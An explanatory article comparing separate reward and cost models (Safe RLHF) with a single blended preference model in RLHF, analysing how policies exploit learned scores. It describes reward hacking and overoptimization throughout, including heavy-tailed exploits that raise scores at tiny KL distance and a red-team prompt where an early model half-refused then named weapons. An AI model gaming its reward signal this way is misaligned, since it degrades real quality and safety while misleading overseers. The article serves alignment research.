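# Whether separate reward and cost models resist exploitation better than one blended preference model

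## What are the two designs, and what counts as exploiting them?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that score highly. Developers usually want answers to be both helpful and harmless, but these aims conflict on some requests. One design combines both aims in a single learned score. The other learns separate scores for helpfulness and harm, and trains the language model to raise the helpfulness score while keeping the harm score below a limit.

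Every learned score contains errors, and training against a score can reward those errors along with real improvements. Two scores might be harder to exploit than one, or training might exploit the harm score instead. Researchers have mostly compared the designs by which trained model a judge prefers, which doesn't measure which score was exploited less.

### From pairs of answers to a trained model

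RLHF usually starts from a model that developers have fine-tuned on example answers. They then collect comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that people often find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. In its running example, a user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source, and the annotator prefers that answer. The training record contains the prompt $x$, the preferred answer $y_w$ and the other answer $y_l$.

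The standard statistical account of such choices is the Bradley-Terry model, from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Adding ten points to every score changes none of these chances, so scores learned from comparisons have no natural zero. They can rank two answers without showing whether either is acceptable.

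To learn the score, developers take a pretrained language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust it until the recorded choices become as likely as possible. For a reward model $R$, meaning a learned scorer of helpfulness, the loss to minimize is

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The language model in training, which the field calls the policy and writes as $\pi$, then produces answers to fresh prompts, and an algorithm shifts its probabilities toward those that score well. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits the size of each update. Left to itself, this process can carry the policy to answers unlike any that annotators compared, where the score is little better than a guess. Developers therefore add a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

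$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how differently two models spread their probability over possible answers, and it is zero when they match. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the charge. The exact solution of this problem is a reweighting of the starting model:

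$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, overscoring an answer by a tenth of a point multiplies its relative probability by about 2.7, and overscoring it by a full point multiplies that probability by about 22,000. Real training stops well short of the exact solution, but the formula shows how much a small error can matter.

### One blended preference model

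The simplest way to handle two aims is to ask annotators which answer is better overall and train one scorer, called a blended preference model, on their judgments. Each annotator decides privately, case by case, how to weigh one aim against the other.

Blending can also happen after annotation. *Constitutional AI* (2022) says that the AI company Anthropic collected its helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons separately. For the harmlessness data, workers did red teaming, writing prompts likely to draw out harmful answers. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that in experiments with mixtures of the two kinds of data, larger preference models were less sensitive to the exact proportions. In such a design, the proportions partly determine how much each goal counts, as a weight would, and the developer fixes them before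 the policy starts to train.

Either way, a single score has to represent everything being judged. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this as lossy compression, in which different behaviours can receive the same score. A middling blended score could belong to a dull, safe answer or to a useful one that contains something dangerous.

### Safe RLHF: a reward, a cost and a limit

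*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separated helpfulness from harmlessness, starting at annotation. Its annotators followed a two-stage scheme from *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which describes a dataset from the same university. In the first stage, an annotator checks a question and its answer together against 14 categories of harm, such as violence, privacy violation and self-harm, and labels the pair "safe" only if it poses no risk in any of them. In the second stage, the annotator ranks answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness ranking is based on clarity, relevance and quality, regardless of harm.

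The separation is imperfect. Annotators in the BeaverTails project see the safety labels while they rank, and the rules require them to rank every safe answer above every unsafe one on harmlessness. Dai and colleagues also found that crowdworkers could struggle with "artificially decoupled preference dimensions", and wrote two guides to help them. In the larger BeaverTails release, annotators agreed about 82% of the time on the safety label but only 62% on helpfulness rankings and 61% on harmlessness rankings, so a cost model trained on such data learns from fairly consistent safety labels and much noisier harmlessness rankings.

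Dai and colleagues illustrate the conflict with the prompt "How to become a serial killer". Answer A refuses and mentions the legal risks, while answer B complies fully and is well organized. B ranks higher on helpfulness, but A ranks higher on harmlessness, and only A counts as safe. An annotator who can give only one overall preference has to choose between them, and the resulting label doesn't show what was traded off. If half the annotators pick each answer, the Bradley-Terry model gives the two answers equal scores.

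In Safe RLHF the reward model trains on the helpfulness rankings with the loss $\mathcal{L}_R$ above. The cost model $C$, a learned scorer of harm, trains on the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels together. Here $y_w$ stands for the *more harmful* answer of the pair, and $s$ equals $+1$ for a harmful answer and $-1$ for a safe one:

$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(C(x,y_w) - C(x,y_l)\big)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(s_w C(x,y_w)\big) + \log\sigma\big(s_l C(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

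The first expectation is the ranking term, the same comparison as before. The second is a classification term, which pushes the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of safe answers below zero. Suppose the cost model gives answer B a cost of 2 and answer A a cost of −1. It assigns a probability of 0.95 to the correct ranking, 0.88 to B's label of harmful and 0.73 to A's label of safe.

Dai and colleagues interpret the classification term as a set of comparisons with an imaginary answer exactly on the border between safe and unsafe, which has a cost of zero. Rankings alone can't determine where zero lies, since adding a constant to every cost leaves them unchanged. The classification term fixes that point, which gives an instruction to keep cost below zero a definite meaning.

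With both models in hand, the aim is to maximize reward while every answer to every prompt has a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning has no practical way to guarantee that for every possible answer, so Dai and colleagues substitute an expected-cost constraint, which applies to the average over all prompts:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big] + d \le 0$$

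Average cost must therefore stay at or below $-d$. This threshold was 0 in the first of three training rounds and −3 in the other two. Limiting the average is a weaker requirement than the original one, because very low costs on some answers can offset the harm in others.

To solve the constrained problem they use the Lagrangian method, which turns the limit into a penalty with a movable weight:

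$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \Big[-\mathbb{E}[R] + \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[C] + d\big)\Big]$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ rises while average cost is above the threshold and falls while average cost is below it. At any moment, the policy trains on reward minus $\lambda$ times cost.

The KL penalty needs some care here, because a large $\lambda$ could otherwise drown it out. Safe RLHF takes half the penalty from the reward, adds the other half to the cost, and divides the combined signal by $1+\lambda$. Leaving aside PPO's limits on update size and an auxiliary loss on instruction data, the policy then maximizes

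$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[C]}{1+\lambda} - \frac{\beta}{2}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The weight on the drift penalty stays at $\beta/2$, or 0.05 in the published runs, whatever the multiplier's value. But the penalty in the second round is based on distance from the model that the first round produced, so over three rounds the policy can move further from the original than the penalty in any one round would suggest.

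### Decoupling is three choices

Dai and colleagues describe their method, Safe RLHF, as decoupling helpfulness from harmlessness. It uses separate labels, separate models and a cost weight that adapts during training, but a developer can adopt some of these without the rest. Anthropic's mixed-data design has separate labels and one model. A fixed-weight penalty has separate labels and separate models, but trains the policy on $R - \nu C$ with a constant $\nu$. Dai and colleagues call this "reward shaping" and use it as a baseline. If Safe RLHF beats a blended preference model, any of the three choices could be responsible. If it beats a well-tuned fixed-weight penalty built on the same two models, the adaptive weight is the more likely cause.

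Direct preference optimization (DPO) complicates this comparison because it trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It inverts the reweighting formula: if training turns the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ into $\pi$, then $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ acts as an implied reward, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. DPO fits this implied reward directly to the recorded choices.

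*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) applies DPO to Safe RLHF's data after merging the separate labels into one ordering, which ranks the more helpful answer higher if both are safe and the safer answer higher otherwise. According to *Suan* (2026), SafeDPO keeps more of the original information by attaching a binary safety label to each answer in an ordinary preference pair.

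Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, kept the two datasets apart and aligned the model in two steps. The main version uses DPO to train the model first on helpfulness, then on safety in a second run that starts from the first run's model and replaces $\beta$ with $\beta/\lambda$. In theory the two steps reach the same policy as joint training, because multiplying two exponential reweightings adds their exponents. They set $\lambda$ by hand, trying a range of values, because they judged that updating it during training would be slow and depend on noisy estimates of the policy's safety.

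| Design | Labels | Learned scorers | Weight between the aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-preference PPO | One overall preference | One blended preference model | None; each annotator decides |
| Fixed-weight penalty | Separate | Reward model and cost model | Constant, chosen before training |
| Safe RLHF | Separate | Reward model and cost model | Multiplier that adapts during training |
| DPO on a combined ordering | Separate, then merged by a rule | None | None; the rule puts safety first |
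| Stepwise DPO | Separate | None | Constant, set by hand |

Single-preference PPO and Safe RLHF differ in all three columns, so comparing them cannot show which choice caused a difference in results. DPO on a combined ordering changes the training algorithm as well.

### Measuring exploitation

Exploitation is a rise in a learned score that an independent judge of the same quality does not confirm. The judge can be a human, or a model that played no part in training. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives a convenient notation. Let $\hat{J}(\pi)$ be the average learned score of a policy's answers and $J(\pi)$ their average true quality, on the same scale. The gap is

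$$g(\pi) = \hat{J}(\pi) - J(\pi)$$

In practice a judge's rating has to stand in for true quality, and Wahi warns that this rating is also imperfect. A gap can also exist before any training if the scorer scores every answer too high. The growth in the gap, $g(\pi) - g(\pi_0)$, where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, therefore tracks exploitation. If a scorer adds two points to every answer's score, the gap doesn't grow, and the scorer still ranks answers correctly.

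Definitions of exploitation differ on whether true quality must fall. Wang and colleagues use the term reward hacking when optimization favours answers that raise the learned score but degrade true quality. The broader definition also includes cases where the learned score rises while the judge's rating stays flat or rises much less. For a cost model, exploitation means that the learned cost falls without a matching fall in the harm a judge sees. Safe RLHF therefore requires measuring two gaps, because close agreement between the reward model and its judge is not evidence about the cost model.

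The measurement comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Collecting human ratings at every stage of training would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then trained policies against a proxy and used the gold model only to score the policies' answers. Because these scores have no natural zero, they shifted each one so that the starting policy averaged zero, which meant that any later gap between the proxy and gold scores came from optimization.

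The proxy score kept climbing as policies moved away from the start, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Under reinforcement learning the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{gold}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

where $a$ reflects the early gains and $b$ the later decline. Larger proxy models had a smaller $b$. Gao and colleagues took the distance between the proxy and gold curves as an indication of how far a policy was exploiting the proxy, and found it almost the same for policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The KL penalty did little good. It had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, and it widened the gap at a given distance from the start. They caution that this result could be sensitive to their training settings, but it is a reason not to count the penalty as a dependable defence in either design.

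The gold model in their setup is itself a reward model, so the experiment leaves out any mismatch between the labels people give and what they actually want. The setup is synthetic but useful, and *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reused it to test a remedy.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) extended the measurement to methods without a separate scorer, such as DPO. They observed that reward hacking is "not well-defined" for DPO, because there is no proxy curve to plot. Using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score, they found that quality again rose and then fell. With looser KL limits, it often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. This shows over-training clearly enough, but they had only a quality curve, whereas Gao and colleagues had both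 a proxy curve and a gold curve.

A scorer's accuracy on held-out comparisons is a poor substitute for the measurement. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak correlation between accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy, and reward models of similar accuracy could produce different policies. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) suggests why the location of errors matters. When a scorer reversed the order of the very best answers, the policy's win rate looked acceptable close to the starting model but collapsed further from it. By the same reasoning, a cost model's most worrying errors are among the answers it rates safest, since training pushes the policy toward them.

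In *Better Call Reward* (2026), learned score and accuracy diverged early in training. Between steps 15 and 45, a model trained on legal questions raised its learned score from −0.350 to −0.088, while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The approximate KL distance was still below 0.01. After the full run, on a larger set of 320 questions, 141 answers had changed from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right, and the answers had become longer and included more citations. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that in RLHF generally, a better proxy score can accompany better, unchanged or worse results on the real target, so each case has to be tested for divergence.

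### Why a better win rate is not enough

A win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one policy's answers to another's. It is evidence about $J$, but exploitation also depends on $\hat{J}$. In an invented example, a policy trained on a blended score gains 1.2 points on that score and 1.0 on the judge's scale, while a policy trained on separate scores gains 3.0 points on its own scores and 1.5 on the judge's scale. The second policy would probably win the comparison. It is the better policy, but it also exploits its scores more, because its two gains differ by 1.5 points and the first policy's differ by only 0.2. Conversely, a policy that has barely been trained will show almost no exploitation and may lose every comparison.

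A gap changes with the units of the score, as Wahi notes, so a blended score and a helpfulness score need a common scale before their gaps can be compared. The Bradley-Terry formula provides one by converting a difference in scores into a predicted chance of winning, which an experimenter can compare with the judge's verdicts. The judge must assess overall preference for a blended model, helpfulness alone for a reward model, and harm alone for a cost model. The two scores should also come under equal pressure during training, and matching the policies on KL distance does not ensure this. Gao and colleagues advise against using KL distance to compare different optimization methods, which consume it at very different rates.

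The win rate can mislead if the prompts favor one model. When Wachi and colleagues used the same red-team prompts to test both helpfulness and safety, they noticed that GPT-4 rated some safety-trained models as more helpful than they seemed to human readers. They switched to 129 benign prompts for helpfulness and kept 83 red-team prompts for safety.

Judges also vary in their independence. Dai and colleagues scored their policies partly with a "unified" reward model and cost model, which they trained on preference data from all three rounds. They did not use these two models to train the policies, but the models share labels and a training method with the ones they did use, and probably some of the same errors. The comparisons by GPT-4 and human evaluators are more independent, but they cover only finished models. The published training curve shows the multiplier and the learned cost during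 the first round, without any judge's ratings.

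## Why might separation help, and what does the mathematics predict?

Separate labels could make each learned score more accurate, leaving less error for training to exploit. But the policy has two scores to exploit, and the weight between them is also an estimate. Which effect is larger depends on how the errors combine, and neither design is better in general.

### Cleaner labels, but two scores to exploit

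The best evidence that separate judgements produce cleaner labels comes from the first round of Safe RLHF. Dai and colleagues report that crowdworkers who judged helpfulness and safety separately agreed with each other on 69.00% of helpfulness judgements and 66.53% of safety judgements, compared with 61.65% when they gave one overall preference. Researchers who inspected a tenth of the labels approved at least 90% of the separate ones but fewer than 80% of the overall preferences.

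That is an advantage of five to seven points in agreement, but it may not be reliable. The separate rankings in the larger BeaverTails release reached only about the same agreement as Dai and colleagues' overall preferences. Agreement also can't reveal errors that annotators share. If they all mistake length for helpfulness, they will agree, and the reward model will learn to favour long answers.

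Separate models also have narrower tasks. Completeness improves an answer to a cooking question but worsens an answer to "How to become a serial killer". A blended preference model has to learn both effects and when each applies. With separate models, the reward model can score completeness as good everywhere while the cost model scores the danger. In Safe RLHF's three rounds, the reward models ranked 76% to 78% of test pairs correctly and the cost models 74% to 76%. These figures can't show that the narrower tasks are easier, because a blended model predicts a different kind of label.

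The most practical benefit of separate models may be that their errors are easier to diagnose. When a blended model gives a bad answer a high score, a developer can't tell whether it overrated the answer's helpfulness or missed the harm. With two models, the developer can compare rewards with helpfulness ratings and costs with safety ratings, then retrain whichever model is wrong. The developer can also change the balance between helpfulness and safety without collecting new labels.

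Separation could also make exploitation easier. An answer can gain undeserved probability because the reward model overrates it or because the cost model underrates its harm, and training will find either kind of error. Collecting two rankings per pair costs more than collecting one, so a fixed budget buys fewer labelled pairs. Safe RLHF sets the multiplier from the average learned cost, so an error in the cost model can affect both the score of each answer and the weight on cost.

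### The optimal policy

For a fixed multiplier $\lambda$, the KL-penalized objective is the same as for reward alone, with $R - \lambda C$ in place of $R$. To solve it for one prompt, define a candidate policy by reweighting the starting model:

$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z_\lambda(x)} \exp\!\left(\frac{R(x,y) - \lambda C(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $Z_\lambda(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives $R - \lambda C = \beta\log(\pi_\lambda/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z_\lambda$. Substituting this into the objective leaves

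$$\beta \log Z_\lambda(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\lambda\big)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi_\lambda$, so $\pi_\lambda$ is the optimal policy.

In the formula, $\lambda$ sets how much an error in the cost counts relative to an error in the reward. At $\lambda = 2$, underrating an answer's cost by half a point raises its probability as much as overrating its reward by a full point. With Safe RLHF's own scaling, the exponent is instead $2(R - \lambda C)/\big(\beta(1+\lambda)\big)$, which equals the exponent above when $\lambda = 1$. Raising $\lambda$ further increases the effect of cost errors and reduces the effect of reward errors.

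### What the constraint adds

The expected-cost constraint can determine the multiplier. If some policy has an expected learned cost strictly below the limit, there is an optimal multiplier $\lambda^*$ for which $\pi_{\lambda^*}$ solves the constrained problem. If $\lambda^*$ is above zero, this policy's expected learned cost equals the limit. No other policy that meets the limit can have a higher reward after the KL penalty, because it would then also score higher than $\pi_{\lambda^*}$ on the weighted objective that $\pi_{\lambda^*}$ maximizes.

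A developer who knew $\lambda^*$ in advance could use it as the constant in a fixed-weight penalty and get the same policy. Any answer that the reward model overrates or the cost model underrates would gain just as much probability under either method. The constraint alone therefore adds no protection against errors in $R$ or $C$.

Keeping the reward and cost models separate provides a way to find the weight on cost, $\lambda^*$. An arbitrary constant generally won't solve the constrained problem. Wachi and colleagues discuss the mistake of assuming that it will, under the name "scalarization fallacy". They also show that $\lambda^*$ can't exceed the reward lost by switching to a cautious policy, divided by that policy's margin below the cost limit. If even cautious policies are only just below the limit, $\lambda^*$ can be very large, and so can the effect of errors in the cost model.

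Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) applied the equivalence in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*. They scored 128 answers to each of 1,000 prompts with Safe RLHF's released reward and cost models. Before any training, they used these scores to calculate the optimal multiplier for each of eight safety targets, then trained a policy with each multiplier. The calculation predicted the improvement in safety, as scored by the cost model, well, and the policies came close to meeting their targets. Because the same cost model supplied both the training signal and the final measurement, the result supports the equivalence for learned scores but doesn't show how much of the improvement an independent judge would confirm.

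The equivalence also holds only for exact solutions. In practice, a multiplier that changes during training might lead to a different policy than a constant one would.

### A Gaussian example

A simple model shows how the errors combine. The numbers are an original calculation, not a published result. Suppose each learned score is a true value plus an error, $R = R^* + e_R$ and $C = C^* + e_C$, with everything normally distributed over the starting model's answers and the errors unrelated to the true values. The combined score $R - \lambda C$ then has an error of $e_R - \lambda e_C$, with variance

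$$\operatorname{Var}(e_R) + \lambda^2 \operatorname{Var}(e_C) - 2\lambda \operatorname{Cov}(e_R, e_C)$$

Let each error have variance 0.5, and let the two errors be independent.

| Multiplier | From reward error | From cost error | Total error variance | Cost model's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.625 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 80% |

The two models are equally accurate, but the multiplier determines which model's errors matter more. At $\lambda = 2$, halving the cost model's error variance would remove 40% of the total error variance, while halving the reward model's would remove only 10%.

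The example also lets us calculate how much of a measured improvement is real. Reweighting normally distributed scores by $\exp((R-\lambda C)/\beta)$ shifts the average of any quantity by its covariance with $R - \lambda C$, divided by $\beta$. If true cost has variance 1 and reward is unrelated to cost, then learned cost has variance 1.5. Average learned cost therefore falls by $1.5\lambda/\beta$, while average true cost falls by $\lambda/\beta$. Only two thirds of the measured fall is real, whatever the values of $\lambda$ and $\beta$. If a constraint requires average learned cost to fall by three points, average true cost falls by two.

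Independent errors are a strong assumption. Safe RLHF trains both models on the same answers, and other work on reward models has found that separately trained scorers often share errors. Shared errors can make the combined score more or less accurate. If both models score long answers too high, their errors have positive covariance and partly cancel. At $\lambda = 1$, a covariance of +0.25 cuts the total error variance from 1 to 0.5. If a calm, professional tone makes an answer look both more helpful and less harmful than it is, the covariance is negative, and at −0.25 it raises the total to 1.5. The share of the measured fall in cost that is real also changes, from two thirds with independent errors to 80% in the positive case and 57% in the negative one.

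A blended model can be compared directly with the separate pair if it estimates the same quantity, $R^* - \lambda C^*$, on the same scale. At a given KL distance, the score with the smaller error variance gives the larger true gain, so the blended model does better when its error variance is below the pair's total. At $\lambda = 1$ with independent errors, that total is 1, so a blended model with an error variance of 0.8 would do better despite being noisier than either separate model. If the separate models' errors had a covariance of +0.25, the total would fall to 0.5, and the blended model's error variance would have to be below that. If annotators implicitly give harm a different weight from the one the developer wants, the blended model also has a systematic error, which more labels of the same kind won't remove.

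### How the errors enter the guarantees

Published bounds allow a more general answer, though a looser one. Wachi and colleagues' Theorems 2 and 3 compare a policy built from estimated scores with the ideal constrained policy. Theorem 2 limits the loss in reward after the KL penalty. Theorem 3 limits how far true safety falls short of the threshold when the learned score says that the policy passes. Both assume that the true scores are weighted sums of known features of the text, and both contain the exponential of

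$$\frac{2}{\beta}\Big(\varepsilon_R + \lambda^* \varepsilon_C + |\lambda^* - \hat\lambda|\,B\Big)$$

Here $\varepsilon_R$ and $\varepsilon_C$ limit the errors in the two scores, $\hat\lambda$ is the multiplier in use, and $B$ is the largest magnitude a score can have. The bounds grow exponentially with reward error, with cost error times the optimal multiplier, and with error in the multiplier. The last term corresponds to the objection about a third estimated quantity.

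The exponential grows quickly with error. With $\beta = 0.1$, $\lambda^* = 1$ and errors of 0.1 in each score, it is about 55. An additional multiplier error of 0.1, with $B = 1$, raises it to about 400. Even at 55, the upper limit on the safety shortfall is about 5.5 points, which rules out no possible shortfall because scores in this example only run from −1 to 1. Actual losses may be far smaller than these limits.

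Huang and colleagues prove limits that grow only in proportion to the scorers' errors on the starting model's answers. But they multiply those errors by a factor that rises with the policy's chi-squared distance from the starting model. This distance penalizes large increases in probability much more heavily than KL divergence does. It is finite when the scores are bounded, but it can still grow exponentially as $\beta$ shrinks.

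*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) gives newer bounds that make the effects of reward and cost errors easier to tell apart. The reward model adds at most $\varepsilon_R^2/(2\beta)$ to the loss when its error is small, and the cost model adds at most $\varepsilon_C$ times an upper limit on the multiplier. With $\beta = 0.1$, errors of 0.02 and a multiplier limit of 1, the bounds are 0.002 and 0.02. The tenfold difference probably arises because a small reward error moves the policy slightly away from an optimum, where the objective is nearly flat, whereas a cost error moves the cost limit.

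Latham and Moharrami also offer a remedy. If the learned cost is never wrong by more than $\varepsilon_C$, lowering the threshold by $\varepsilon_C$ guarantees that the policy meets the original limit on true average cost, at some loss of reward. This guarantee requires an error bound that holds for every answer, and they caution that theirs doesn't automatically apply to neural reward models trained end to end.

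### When errors have heavy tails

The Gaussian example also understates the risk of extreme errors. In a light-tailed distribution such as the normal, the chance of an error above $t$ shrinks at least exponentially as $t$ grows. In a heavy-tailed distribution, it shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so very large errors are rare but not negligible.

When errors in the learned score have heavy tails, the KL penalty can fail completely. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average learned score while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model. It does this by making a few wildly overrated answers slightly more common. Suppose the chance of an error above $t$ is $1/t^3$. Raising the probability of errors above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% adds at least 10 points to the average score, at a KL distance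 of about 0.15. Errors above a million can add the same 10 points at a probability of one in 100,000 and a distance of only 0.0003. Almost every answer is unchanged, so true quality stays at the starting model's level. If the chance of an error above $t$ were $e^{-t}$ instead, raising the probability of errors above 1,000 to 1% would take a distance of about 10.

Separating the scores doesn't avoid this problem. If either error has a heavy tail in the direction that training favours, so does the error in $R - \lambda C$, because a positive multiplier rescales the tail without making it lighter. For the cost model, the dangerous errors are underestimates. A tiny share of answers with hugely negative learned costs could bring the average below any threshold while the other answers remained as harmful as before. The optimal-policy formula also fails, because $Z_\lambda$ becomes infinite.

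Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for heavy tails, using random text, answers from a chat model and text found by searching for unusually high scores. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. Using the best text from the search 1% of the time would have raised average reward by only 0.026, at a KL distance of 13.35. Neither model was a cost model, but Huang and colleagues found that the Safe RLHF cost model's outputs appeared bounded on the starting model's answers. Neither test could cover every answer that training might reach.

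Light tails are reassuring only if errors are also independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that when both conditions hold and true quality has no upper bound, weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit. The gold scores of Gao and colleagues' policies peaked and then fell, so at least one of these conditions evidently failed. Kwa and colleagues think dependence between error and quality is the more likely explanation. They give an example in which a scorer makes large errors on middling answers and none on very good or very bad ones. Selecting for higher and higher scores then picks mostly overrated middling answers, even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero at each level of quality.

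A commenter on *catastrophic goodhart in rl with kl penalty*, a forum version of the argument, objected that true utility is probably as heavy-tailed as the error. The commenter argued that if the two are not independent, the result could be catastrophic, harmless or even beneficial. This is a fair objection to using the theorem as a forecast. The theorem proves that bad policies with a small KL distance exist, but Kwa and colleagues agree that whether training finds them depends on the training dynamics.

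One response is to change the penalty. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace KL divergence with Rényi divergence, a family of measures that penalizes large increases in probability more heavily. Under one member of the family, an answer's weight grows in proportion to its score above a cutoff instead of exponentially. They prove that this keeps the gain in learned reward finite for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores. To test it, they raised an ordinary reward model's scores to powers as high as ten. Under the KL penalty, the rating from a separate, stronger reward model rose and then collapsed while the training reward generally kept climbing. The two scores tracked each other more closely under higher-order Rényi penalties. Because the heavy tails were artificial, the experiment shows what the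 remedy can do but not how often it would be needed. Changing the penalty would also undermine Wachi and colleagues' two-step method, which relies on exponents adding.

Another response is to bound the reward. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) subtracted the reward of a reference answer from that of the model's answer and passed the difference through a sigmoid, which levels off at one. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model with PPO and had DeepSeek-V3, which played no part in training, compare its answers with those of the starting model. With the unmodified reward, the learned reward kept rising while the win rate fell, and the final length-adjusted win rate on a standard benchmark was 0.1%. With the sigmoid, it was 70.8%. Clipping rewards to a band around their running average left the win rate at zero, so the form of the bound matters.

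A similar bound on the cost model would limit how far one supposedly very safe answer could lower the average cost. Bounding only the low end would probably be wiser. Kwa and colleagues warn that clipping a score can distort the goal when extreme values are real, and a few answers may be harmful enough to deserve a very high cost.

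## What happened when Safe RLHF was compared with one blended preference model?

Dai and colleagues trained one policy with Safe RLHF and another with ordinary PPO on a single overall preference. Both methods made the model more helpful, but harmlessness improved much less with the single preference. In a larger comparison by an overlapping group, separate labels also mostly did better. Neither experiment measured exploitation, and Dai and colleagues deliberately chose policies from before they thought over-optimization had set in.

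### Three rounds of Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a version of Meta's LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on 52,000 example instructions, partly because it gives both harmless and harmful answers to the same prompt. They trained it for three rounds, producing Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. In each round, they sampled three to six answers per prompt from the latest model, and crowdworkers checked the answers against the 14 harm categories and ranked them. The researchers then trained a new reward model and cost model before training the policy again.

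From the second round on, researchers also attacked the latest model and added prompts that exposed new weaknesses. In one prompt, they asked Beaver-v1 for the ideal murder weapon. It said it could not answer, then suggested a small concealed knife or a semiautomatic gun, then refused again. Dai and colleagues regard such partly harmful answers as an intermediate stage in becoming both more helpful and more harmless. One would also expect such answers if refusal phrases lowered the learned cost regardless of what followed them, but they don't report the cost of this answer, so there is no way to tell.

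By the end of training, the share of answers that crowdworkers judged harmful had fallen from 53.08% for Alpaca-7B to 2.45% for Beaver-v3. When human evaluators compared the models' answers, Beaver-v3's Elo rating, a score computed from wins and losses, was 363.86 points higher than Alpaca-7B's for helpfulness and 237.98 points higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, a model with those leads would win about 89% of comparisons on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness. With GPT-4 as the judge, the lead was smaller for helpfulness (244.91 points) and slightly larger for harmlessness (268.31). Dai and colleagues call the two sets of ratings almost consistent, though they differ by 119 points on helpfulness.

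These are large improvements in judged quality, and the fall in harm is too big to dismiss as an artefact of the cost model. But the crowdworkers who judged the final answers applied the same definition of safety that the cost model had learned, so both would miss any kind of harm outside the 14 categories. A tenth of the red-team prompts also went into the evaluation set, so the test partly covers the kinds of attack that the later rounds trained against.

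The scorers were far from perfect, including the "unified" models that Dai and colleagues used for evaluation.

| Test | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Unified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model: ranking two answers | 78.13% | 75.73% | 77.32% | 73.95% |
| Cost model: ranking two answers | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% | 70.44% |
| Cost model: safe or harmful | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% | 85.83% |

Between the first and second rounds, the cost model's error rate on safety labels rose from 4.4% to 15.5%. Each round's cost model was applied to answers from a newer policy, which had already been trained against an earlier cost model. Such answers may be harder to classify, but the red-team prompts introduced in the second round would also raise the error rate.

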